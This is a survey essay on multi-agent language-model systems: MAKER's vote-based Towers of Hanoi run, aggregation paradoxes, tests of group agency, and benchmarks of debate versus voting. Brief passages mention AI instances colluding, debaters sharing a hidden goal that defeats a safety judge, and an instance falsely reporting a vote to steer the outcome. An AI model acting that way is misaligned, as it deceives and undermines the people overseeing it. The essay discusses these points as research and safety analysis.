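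A vote can do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

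### One move per call

Meyerson and his colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575.

According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed completely on versions of the puzzle with more than about eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a similar test in which the prompt included the algorithm. The failures on long sequences were consistent with small random errors accumulating, rather than with reasoning breaking down. Voting is well suited to removing random errors.

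MAKER gives each instance a single move. The harness sends the instance the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for finding the next move. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The instance replies with a move and the resulting position.

The harness discards any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples another. It counts identical replies as votes until one reply has three more than any other (k = 3). The winning position then goes into the prompts for the next step.

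All the instances ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each step needed at least three replies, so the whole run took more than 3.1 million replies. To choose the model, Meyerson and colleagues used each candidate's price and error rate to estimate the cost of a complete run. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest proprietary option for the whole task and saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable.

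MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. This is compatible with how badly groups did on the Minecraft tasks of Kim's team, where each step also depended on the one before, because those groups divided the work and used tokens on messages. MAKER repeats each small piece of work several times, and its instances receive only the last move and the position from one another.

### The chance of finishing

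The voting rule has a simple formula if all wrong replies at a step give the same answer, because each vote then goes either to the right answer, with probability p, or to the wrong one, with probability 1 − p.

Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins by k. If it contains j votes for the rival, it contains j + k for the right answer, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the rival wins by k, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever j is. The total chances of a right and a wrong decision must therefore have the same ratio, which gives

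P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To finish without an error, the system must get all s steps right:

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

For p = 0.99 and s = 1,048,575, the results are as follows.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Expected wrong decisions in the run | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
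| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99, so the necessary k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than this example assumes. Its shorter replies were wrong roughly once in 1,000, which would give a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing at k = 3.

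The formula also shows why the steps have to be small. When an instance makes m moves per call, two replies count as the same only if all m moves match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99, a run with 1,000 moves per call would cost about 23,000 times as much as a run with one move per call.

Assuming a single rival answer is cautious, because scattered wrong answers rarely build up a lead. The formula also assumes, more favourably to MAKER, that p is above one half and the same at every step, and that all errors are independent. One exceptional step could make the whole run fail. If p were 0.4 at one step, the right answer would win there only 23 per cent of the time at k = 3, and a larger k would lower its chances further.

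### Shared errors at single steps

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues gave the same 10,000 random steps to gpt-4.1-mini twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence against widespread shared errors. If the model got one reply in 1,000 wrong, always on the same steps, about ten steps would have been wrong in both runs. But a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a handful of steps among a million that the model usually gets wrong.

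The full run did contain a few. At step 10,241, the harness needed 18 votes to reach a decision. In the printed examples of the two losing answers, both instances read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The top disk was number 2, so the move was illegal. The harness counted these as different answers, and so split the votes for the shared misreading, only because one instance happened to write disk 13 at the beginning of the list and the other at the end.

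An ordinary program could have rejected both answers. The harness checked that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once, but not that the move was legal.

Discarding suspicious replies reduced such shared errors. Among replies longer than about 700 tokens, around one in ten was wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also compared the strict format check with a program that repaired malformed replies. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when replies were repaired and the length limit was high. The strict check prevented some of these cases, apparently because a malformed reply often means the instance is already confused.

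### Where the goal resides

The two-sentence method in the prompt predicts every one of the million moves, so attributing a single objective to the system doesn't help explain why they are consistent. The instances didn't decide when to stop either, since a loop in the harness counted the steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method to test models' ability to execute a plan separately from their ability to find one.

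The prompt also states a goal, which is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The method achieves this only with an even number of disks. With 19 disks, it would build the tower on the second peg, so a system that pursued the goal would have to depart from the method, for example by moving the smallest disk in the other direction. The experiment did not test this case. The system seems more likely to follow the method and finish on the wrong peg, because an instance that makes one move can hardly tell where the tower will end up a quarter of a million moves later. Voting would make that outcome more reliable.

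Correcting instances that depart from the method is one sign of a shared goal, and MAKER does this, but only within the current step. If a wrong move won the vote, the next instances would take the resulting position as given. The puzzle can be solved from every legal position, but the supplied method usually fails from positions off its own path. The system would keep moving disks until the step count ran out.

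Meyerson and colleagues compare voting to the error correction that protects computer memory and communications. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise classifies voting as random redundancy, in which a system repeats an unreliable operation and relies on agreement. This seems a better description than "one optimizer". Error-correcting memory preserves whatever a program stores in it, but we don't attribute the program's purpose to the memory. The behavioural standard also requires consistent choices across varied situations, but this run covers only one puzzle from one starting position.

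Meyerson and colleagues see a safety advantage in this design. An instance with a narrow task is easier to confine and audit, and has less opportunity to collude with others. But it can't recognize that a harmless-looking step belongs to a harmful plan, so any check on the overall goal has to happen where somebody chooses the method.

### Without a supplied method

Voting works only if the right answer is likely to appear and no wrong answer is more likely. This condition is less certain to hold when models have to find a method than when they follow one. When Meyerson and colleagues gave models no strategy, the models most often suggested the one that MAKER used, so a vote might have selected it. But every later move would have depended on that one vote. If the models also suggested this strategy most often for 19 disks, the vote would have selected a method that fails.

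*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report from a mathematics competition, starts from the premise that copies with the same prompt repeat the same systematic mistakes, but it rejects giving voters different strategies as a way to make their errors less alike. According to Bay and Yearick, the report found that sampling with more randomness already removed most of the correlation between errors.

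Counting votes is also hard when answers have no standard form. Two instances that repair the online shop's checkout may write different code with the same effect, and a harness that requires exact matches would count these as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent. That model would also make mistakes, and they might recur at every step.

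Some choices have no correct answer. When the shop's instances have to rank speed against exactness, p is undefined until someone decides which matters more. A vote on this shows only which ranking the prompt and the model's training make most common.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that devised its own plan, testing it on the multiplication of large numbers. Some instances proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and an operation to combine the results. Other instances voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on each part up to a fixed depth. It then solved the small problems and combined the answers, again by vote. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required to win, reaching 100 per cent on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on those with two six-digit numbers.

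Cognizant describes idea generation, planning and verification as the next step for this approach. Multiplication tests only part of that, because each problem still has one right answer, so instances that solve it correctly write the same digits.

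## Whether a voting rule turns a group into one agent

Voting on connected questions one at a time can produce a contradiction, even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three instances have to decide whether to release a new version of a program. They all agree that it should be released if the tests are adequate and the change is safe, and held back otherwise.

| | Are the tests adequate? | Is the change safe? | Release it? |
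|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Instance 2 | yes | no | no |
| Instance 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each instance follows the rule, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the release. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that bases decisions on connected judgments. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable. But all three vote against the purchase, because each denies a different condition.

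The votes can also be months apart. A party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting other spending. Coding agents that vote on one design decision after another could contradict themselves in the same way, even if each vote looked reasonable on its own.

### How often majorities contradict themselves

With three instances and two conditions, the contradiction occurs only when one instance accepts both conditions and the other two each reject a different one. Suppose the program is ready for release, each instance judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, and all errors are independent. There are six ways to assign the three positions to the three instances, so the probability of a contradiction is 6 × 0.49 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 13 per cent.

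In this example, adding voters makes the problem worse. An instance favours the release only if it accepts both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A large group will almost certainly accept each condition but probably reject the release. With 101 instances, the probability of a contradiction is about 58 per cent. If the instances are right about each condition 80 per cent of the time, each favours the release with probability 0.64. The probability of a contradiction then falls from 10 per cent with three instances to about 0.2 per cent with 101.

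Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend Condorcet's jury theorem to connected questions. If the theorem's conditions hold for every question, contradictions between the majority's answers become vanishingly rare as the group grows, because the majority converges on the true answers, which are consistent. Dietrich and List call these conditions very unrealistic, and the instances in the 70 per cent example don't meet them on the release question.

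No one seems to have published a count of how often majorities of language models contradict themselves in this way. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most multi-agent systems look for a single solution and choose it by majority vote, a judge or consensus. This may be why the problem has received little attention.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a different voting rule could avoid the problem. Their theorem covers every rule that turns the yes-or-no judgments of two or more members into judgments of the group. The questions must include whether each of two separate claims is true and whether both are true. They set three conditions for the rule.

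1. *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent and answers every question.
2. *Anonymity*: only the number of members on each side matters, and not who they are.
3. *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always give the group a rational set of judgments. A rational set answers every question, contains no contradiction, and includes whatever follows from its judgments.

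The release example contains the core of the proof. Two instances accept that the tests are adequate, two accept that the change is safe, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support must get the same answer, so the group has to accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must accept that the first two claims are both true, since it has to answer every question. That implies the tests are adequate, which the group has not accepted. List and Pettit extend the argument to groups of any size.

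Systematicity is the easiest of the three conditions to question, because it prevents a group from treating the reasons for a decision differently from the decision itself. However, a later theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, allows the rule to treat different claims differently. It still requires that the group's judgment on each claim dep

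depend only on the votes on that claim, and that the group accept whatever all its members accept. For questions connected like those in the release example, the only rules that meet these requirements and always give rational results are dictatorships, in which one fixed member decides everything.

Combining numerical estimates can cause the same problem. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which each expert calculates by multiplying the first two figures. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. The averages don't match either. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for such cases too, under somewhat different conditions.

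### Ways out and what they cost

The harness could count votes only on the two conditions and derive the release decision from those votes. The group would then be consistent, but it would release the program even though two of its three members would vote against release. This method violates systematicity. The members must also agree on which questions count as conditions, and List and Pettit point out that one person's conclusion may be another's premise.

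Voting on the conditions also makes manipulation possible. Instance 2 thinks the change is unsafe, and it could block the release by falsely reporting that the tests are inadequate as well. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that lets votes on one question affect the group's judgment on another will sometimes give some member an opportunity like this. Whether the member takes that opportunity depends on what it knows about the other votes and whether it cares about honesty as well as the outcome.

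The instances could instead vote only on the release. In the example, they would hold the program back. But the group would then have no view on the tests or on safety, so the program's developers wouldn't know what to fix.

The two procedures also make errors at different rates. With the same 70 per cent accuracy as before, three instances approve a ready program 61.5 per cent of the time if they vote on the conditions, and 48.5 per cent if they vote only on the release. If the tests are adequate but the change is unsafe, they wrongly approve the program 16.9 per cent of the time when voting on the conditions and 11.4 per cent when voting on the release. A developer who fears a faulty release more than a delay might therefore prefer a vote on the release alone.

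A third procedure takes the questions in a fixed order and lets earlier answers limit later ones. If the group votes on the tests and then on safety, it accepts both and has to release the program. If it votes on the release first and the tests second, it rejects the release and accepts the tests, so it has to count the change as unsafe, although two of the three instances think it is safe. The group's answers are always consistent, but whoever sets the order can determine the outcome.

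Letting one member decide gives up anonymity. The group's judgments are consistent if that member's are, but the other members can no longer outvote its mistakes. An orchestrator that reads its subagents' reports and makes the decision itself plays this deciding role. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which an authority decides only when the votes produce a contradiction, and whose decision the other members can appeal.

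MAKER used voting to correct errors, and it avoided the dilemma because its harness compared whole replies. Each reply contained both a move and the resulting position, so the winner was always one instance's complete answer. In the release example, all three complete answers differ, so this kind of vote would end in a tie.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With three connected questions, accepting a claim only if more than two thirds of the members support it guarantees consistency. In a group of three, this means all three must agree. The instances in the example don't all agree on any question, so the group would reach no decisions.

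Finally, the members could discuss the questions until their views become more compatible. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on everything. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might produce such a lineup, but they leave open how well it works.

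The evidence for language models is not encouraging. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) studied groups of models on questions without a correct answer, using a measure of group reasoning developed for citizens' assemblies. Discussion brings people's views closer together, but it spread the models' views further apart, although they had started with only about a third of the diversity of human groups. Even when models agree, they may agree only superficially. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, a technique for reading internal states found the premise of the original answer in some agents that no longer stated it. This doesn't show that the agents still believed the premise, but a harness that counts only stated answers would not detect any such difference.

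A group can act on its judgments only if they are reasonably consistent, but consistency doesn't give the group a goal. A harness that derives every release decision from two votes will be consistent regardless of what the instances are trying to achieve.

### Predicting a group as one decision-maker

Jørgensen and colleagues use a group's behaviour, rather than the logic of its judgments, to decide whether it is an agent. They count a group as an agent if an observer can replace it with a single goal-directed decision-maker in a simpler model and still correctly predict how the group's behaviour changes under interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of the system, such as a new reward.

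They describe the system as a *causal game*, a diagram in which arrows show how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Each of these variables has a mechanism that determines how it responds to its inputs. A decision's mechanism is the decision-maker's policy. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, and policies elsewhere in the system may change in response. A decision-maker is an agent with a given utility function if its policy achieves the highest expected utility whatever the other mechanisms are.

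*Causal abstraction* connects this detailed game to a simpler one. It uses two translations, τ for outcomes and ω for interventions. The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(outcome) in the detailed model after y) = P(outcome in the simple model after ω(y))

Intervening in the real system and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as making the corresponding change in the simple model.

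Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, which leads to a new state and possibly a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to maximize the predicted reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate, so neither directly tries to maximize the actual reward.

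Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, action 1 leads to it with probability 0.9, and the system otherwise ends up in state 0. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.8, and state 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts a reward with probability 0.24 for action 0 and 0.73 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0. If we model the actor and critic as one agent that maximizes the actual reward, we can predict both choices. We can also explain why the whole system has an incentive to influence the state, which a standard analysis of the separate parts misses.

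The combined agent is non-trivial because its choice changes with the rewards. A constant utility function would also fit this behaviour, but it would not predict the change.

### When a group cannot be an agent

Proposition 16 in the paper is, roughly, that parts with fixed policies can't combine into a whole that adapts its policy to a goal. It applies to valid simple models in which every possible change corresponds to some change in the detailed system. If the translation keeps all the information that the simple model's decision-maker receives, and none of the decision-maker's parts ever changes its policy in response to other mechanisms, then the decision-maker is not a non-trivial agent.

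How the proposition applies to language models depends on how the observer draws the diagram. If the observer treats the whole context as an input, an instance with fixed weights has a fixed policy, even though it responds to other instances' messages. If the observer treats the prompt as part of the policy, an orchestrator that rewrites a subagent's prompt changes that policy, and the proposition may no longer apply.

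Jørgensen and colleagues also show that two agents with exactly the same utility function may not form one agent. In a software version of their example, two instances each choose a data format. The result is worth 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if their choices differ. If both currently use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent in control of both choices would pick the new format. The pair would too if each instance correctly assumed that the other would adapt to its choice. Collective agency therefore also depends on how each member expects the others to respond.

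### Five countries and three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues then used a simulation to measure how well different voting rules make a group resemble one agent. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries with populations from 99 to 412. Each country decides by vote how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility function

u = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Here q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The number a measures the citizen's benefit from the polluting activity, b makes the benefit level off, and d measures the harm from global pollution. These numbers differ between citizens. An intervention lowers a for some or all citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

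The simple model replaces each country with one agent whose utility has the same form, with its own values A, B and D. Such an agent's best choice is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affect A/B for each country. They then used the simple model to predict pollution after 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution level without any intervention, averaged over many draws for the random rule. The table gives average errors, summed over the five countries.

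| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make it in their interest to report honestly. The country then chooses the level of pollution that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. The sum of functions of the form above has the same form, where A is the sum of the a's, B the sum of the b's and D the sum of the d's. Each country is therefore exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes, so the result was certain in advance, apart from the error the network made in learning the translation.

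Under *median voting*, a country adopts the level preferred by the citizen in the middle. That citizen's utility function also has the assumed form, but an intervention can change which citizen is in the middle. In a country with a hundred or more citizens, the new middle citizen usually wants almost the same level as the old one, which probably explains why the model still predicts well.

Under a *random dictator*, each country draws one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's preferences. After each draw, the country behaves exactly like an agent, but the next draw may give it different goals. Because the outcome depends so much on the draw, the baseline also has a large error. If each country drew a dictator once and kept that person, the simple model would fit exactly.

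A voting rule can therefore make a group consistent without making it predictable, or the reverse. A random dictator always gives the group one member's consistent judgments, but not a stable objective. Median voting made the simulated countries predictable as agents, although medians can contradict one another when a group has to answer several connected questions. The simulation avoids that problem because each country decides only one number.

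### How much the simulation shows

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It used no language models, and known equations defined the citizens' preferences. The simulation assumed that the countries always reach an equilibrium, in which none of them can gain by changing only its own behavior. It also assumed that a country's utility has the same form as a citizen's, and that interventions never change D/B. The last assumption is known to be true only for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting.

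Another weakness is that the simple model can fit any five levels of pollution exactly, by setting each country's A/B to 2(q + (D/B)·Q). The network can set a different A/B for every intervention, so the model could fit any outcome that depends predictably on the citizens' preferences, whether or not the country pursues a goal. The low errors show that the outcomes were predictable, but not that treating the countries as agents helped to predict them. Jørgensen and colleagues could have tested this by training a similar network to predict pollution directly, but they report no such comparison.

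### Applying the test to model instances

To apply the test to the three instances that decide on releases, an experimenter would first have to name a possible objective, such as maximizing the value of each release minus the expected harm from faults. They would then choose interventions and state in advance what each one corresponds to in the simple model. Telling every instance that faults now do ten times as much harm should make a group with this objective approve fewer risky changes and ask for more tests. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning changes nothing in the simple model, so the group should decide as before.

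Other interventions could affect only one instance, such as giving it a false test report or telling it to value speed above everything else. The experimenter would have to run each case many times, because instances give varying answers and the test compares probabilities. The experimenter should also keep some interventions for a final check after fixing the translation, since otherwise they could adjust the translation to fit almost any behaviour.

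The agent model would also need to outperform stronger alternatives than a baseline that predicts no change. One alternative could predict the group's decisions from the orchestrator's prompt alone, and another from each instance's separate answers and the voting rule. If either predicted the decisions as well as the agent model, there would be little reason to attribute a goal to the group. Researchers have taken a different approach with a guessing game, using information theory to measure coordination.

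Some of these steps are harder with language models than in the simulation. Nobody can read an instance's preferences from an equation, and instances that keep responding to one another may never reach an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium models don't describe how agents change while learning.

They propose the test for groups of language models but have not run it, and no one else appears to have published an attempt. They suggest using it to check that agents are *not* acting as one. In some safety proposals, two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot false claims. This protection could fail if the debaters shared a goal other than helping the judge find the truth.

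## Debate against a plain vote

Most debates between language models are more cooperative than those in the safety proposals, because no instance has to defend a particular side. Yilun Du and four colleagues introduced the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023).

Suppose five instances have to calculate 4 + 6 × 3 + 5 − 8 ÷ 2. Each first answers alone, and three get 23, which is right, while two get 31 because they added 4 and 6 before multiplying. The harness then sends each instance the question again with all five replies, and asks it to revise its answer using the other four as advice. All five reply at the same time, and the harness passes on the new replies in the next round. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* that the instances see each other's reasoning as well as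 the results. An instance that got 31 can therefore find the step where it went wrong.

The debate may continue until the instances agree, although they may never do so. Alternatively, the harness may stop the debate after a fixed number of rounds and take a vote, or an arbiter may read the exchange and rule. Meiklejohn describes a design with an arbiter by Tian Liang and colleagues, in which two debaters are told to disagree and a judge can end the debate early. Liang and colleagues argued that a model already confident of a wrong answer can't correct itself by reflection alone.

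### Separating the vote from the exchange

A debate that ends in a vote could outperform a single instance simply because it collects several answers. To measure what the discussion adds, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on five instances' first answers with a vote after they had debated for two, three or five rounds. The paper tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each. The benchmarks cover arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday situations, common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies.

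The debates also differed in who read whose replies. In a decentralized debate, every instance read all the others' replies. In a sparse debate, each read only those of its neighbours in a ring. In a centralized debate, one instance combined the replies and wrote the next answer. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
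| Vote without debate | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |
| Decentralized debate, 2 rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6929 |
| Decentralized debate, 5 rounds | 0.7050 | 0.6761 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 0.7330 | 0.6990 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 0.7160 | 0.6752 |
| Centralized debate, 2 rounds | 0.6551 | 0.6094 |
| Centralized debate, 5 rounds | 0.6672 | 0.5670 |

With Qwen, the vote gained 4.9 points over a single instance and the best debate gained 1.7. With Llama, the gains were 10.4 and 7.9 points. The vote also needs only five replies, while a two-round debate needs fifteen.

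Most of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the two-round decentralized debate scored 76. Without that benchmark, the debate averages 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. With Llama, the vote stays about 2 points ahead of the best two-round debate even without arithmetic. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it usually does harm.

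The comparison also depends on how the harness extracts the answers. When Choi and colleagues told the instances to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 per cent on school mathematics and the debate 88.7. When they extracted answers with the method from Du's work, the vote scored 67.0 and the debate 75.3. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore come from correct replies whose answers were extracted wrongly.

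Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote beat the best debate by 0.3 points on school mathematics and tied with it on everyday situations. With three instances of GPT-4, the best debate came within a point of the vote on all four benchmarks. Debate did slightly better than the vote on medicine when the instances had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring up to 84.2 per cent against 82.4.

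### Why an exchange may leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain the small effect of debate with a mathematical model. Each instance has a weight for every possible answer. To reply, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which on average gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the total weight. It then picks an answer using those probabilities. After reading a round of replies, including its own, it adds one to an answer's weight for each reply that gave that answer.

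Let A be an instance's total weight, p the right answer's share of it, and n the number of replies it reads. Suppose the instances it reads, itself included, have an average belief of p as well. Then about np of the n replies will be right on average, and the expected new belief is

E[new p] = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game may rise or fall with each bet, but its expected change is zero.

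The condition on average beliefs holds if the instances start identical and all read one another. It can fail in a ring, where instances with different neighbours develop different beliefs.

For example, suppose five identical instances each give the right answer a weight of 6 and a single wrong answer a weight of 4, so that p is 60 per cent. The third column of the table shows each instance's belief after one round.

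| Right replies out of five | Probability | New belief if each reply adds 1 | New belief if each right reply adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Average | | 60.0% | 66.2% |

The average belief stays at 60 per cent, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the five falls slightly, from 68.3 per cent before the exchange to 67.5 per cent after it. All five instances have read the same replies and moved in the same direction, so their later answers are less independent.

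The model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate. Its instances count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so a careful calculation and a careless one have equal influence. If instances can recognize a better argument, a right reply should add more weight than a wrong one. The last column shows that if it adds twice as much, the average belief rises to 66.2 per cent in one round. If wrong replies are more persuasive and add twice as much instead, the average falls to 53.6 per cent.

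To estimate how much such recognition could help, Choi and colleagues ran a debate in which the harness had the right answers and froze an instance's answer once it was right. Qwen's average after five decentralized rounds rose from about 71 per cent to 83. This is a generous upper limit, because the harness also froze lucky guesses. Two practical versions, which encouraged instances to keep or adopt the previous round's majority answer, improved on ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3 per cent, slightly below the plain vote.

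The measured beliefs were sometimes less steady than the model predicts. Qwen's individual accuracy on medicine was 80.2 per cent in both the first and fifth rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. In arithmetic, single instances scored 81.4 per cent on average, while the debaters scored 54.0 per cent in the first round. In formal logic and arithmetic, the exchange seems to have favoured wrong answers, which the model rules out.

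### Conformity and minorities that were right

An exchange can do harm through conformity, when an instance gives up a right answer because the others disagree. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models often moved from correct to incorrect answers during debate, and that accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu showed that debates between similar models tend to converge on the majority's opinion. According to Choi and colleagues, this happens even when that opinion is a common misconception.

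Instances might also converge because they reconsider the question, regardless of what the others wrote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of communication by having the same agents reflect without communicating. When the first majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous agreement on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time for both the Qwen and the Llama model. Without communication, this happened 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama. After three turns of debate, a group carried about as much information as 1.07 independent voters.

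The effect of debate on accuracy varied with the subject. It lowered Llama's majority accuracy on knowledge questions from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent, but raised it on safety questions from 73.9 to 78.1 per cent.

In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reported a similar figure from Outshift, a unit of the network company Cisco. It said that Outshift staged debates among teams of five agents, and that 75 per cent ended with every agent agreeing on the wrong outcome. Outshift sponsored the article, which cites no study for the figure and does not identify the questions or models used. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats the figure from a piece by MIT Technology Review's custom content arm. No underlying study appears to be public, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim.

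A single percentage means little unless we know which questions were debated. The 76 per cent figure in *Who Convinced Whom?* applies only to debates that began with a wrong majority. On a set that included easy questions, Qwen's debates ended in wrong agreement 13.7 per cent of the time.

Debate is most useful when it overturns a wrong majority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that this rarely happened on logic problems but contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of position. Agents that started in a correct majority were right at the end over 97 per cent of the time, so debate could improve little in those cases.

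A majority vote can reject many correct minority answers. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) held debates between three models from different developers on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, 686 debates still ended in a 2:1 split, and the minority was right in 175 of them, or 25.5 per cent. A majority vote scored 74.3 per cent across all the questions. Choosing the minority answer whenever it was right would have raised the score to 84.3 per cent.

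Telling a group which member to trust may not help. Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams failed to match their most capable member even when they knew who the expert was, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). The agents tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

### Changing what instances read and how votes count

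Several papers from 2026 propose ways to make disagreement last longer or to use it better. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds an instance that reads all the replies after each round and selects those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. The harness passes these on unchanged. If three instances give answers A, A and B, the two that answered A read only B in the next round. Each prompt also includes the last majority answer and a score for how confident the model was in each reply. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six of Choi's seven benchmarks.

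| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Ordinary debate beat the vote with two of the four models. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, with which Choi and colleagues found that the vote did better, so the comparison seems to depend on the set-up. The method that selects replies beat both ordinary debate and the vote with every model. Adding only the majority answer or only the confidence scores never did as well as the full method, which suggests the selection itself helps. But the method uses many more replies than the vote, and its lead was only 1.1 points with Falcon.

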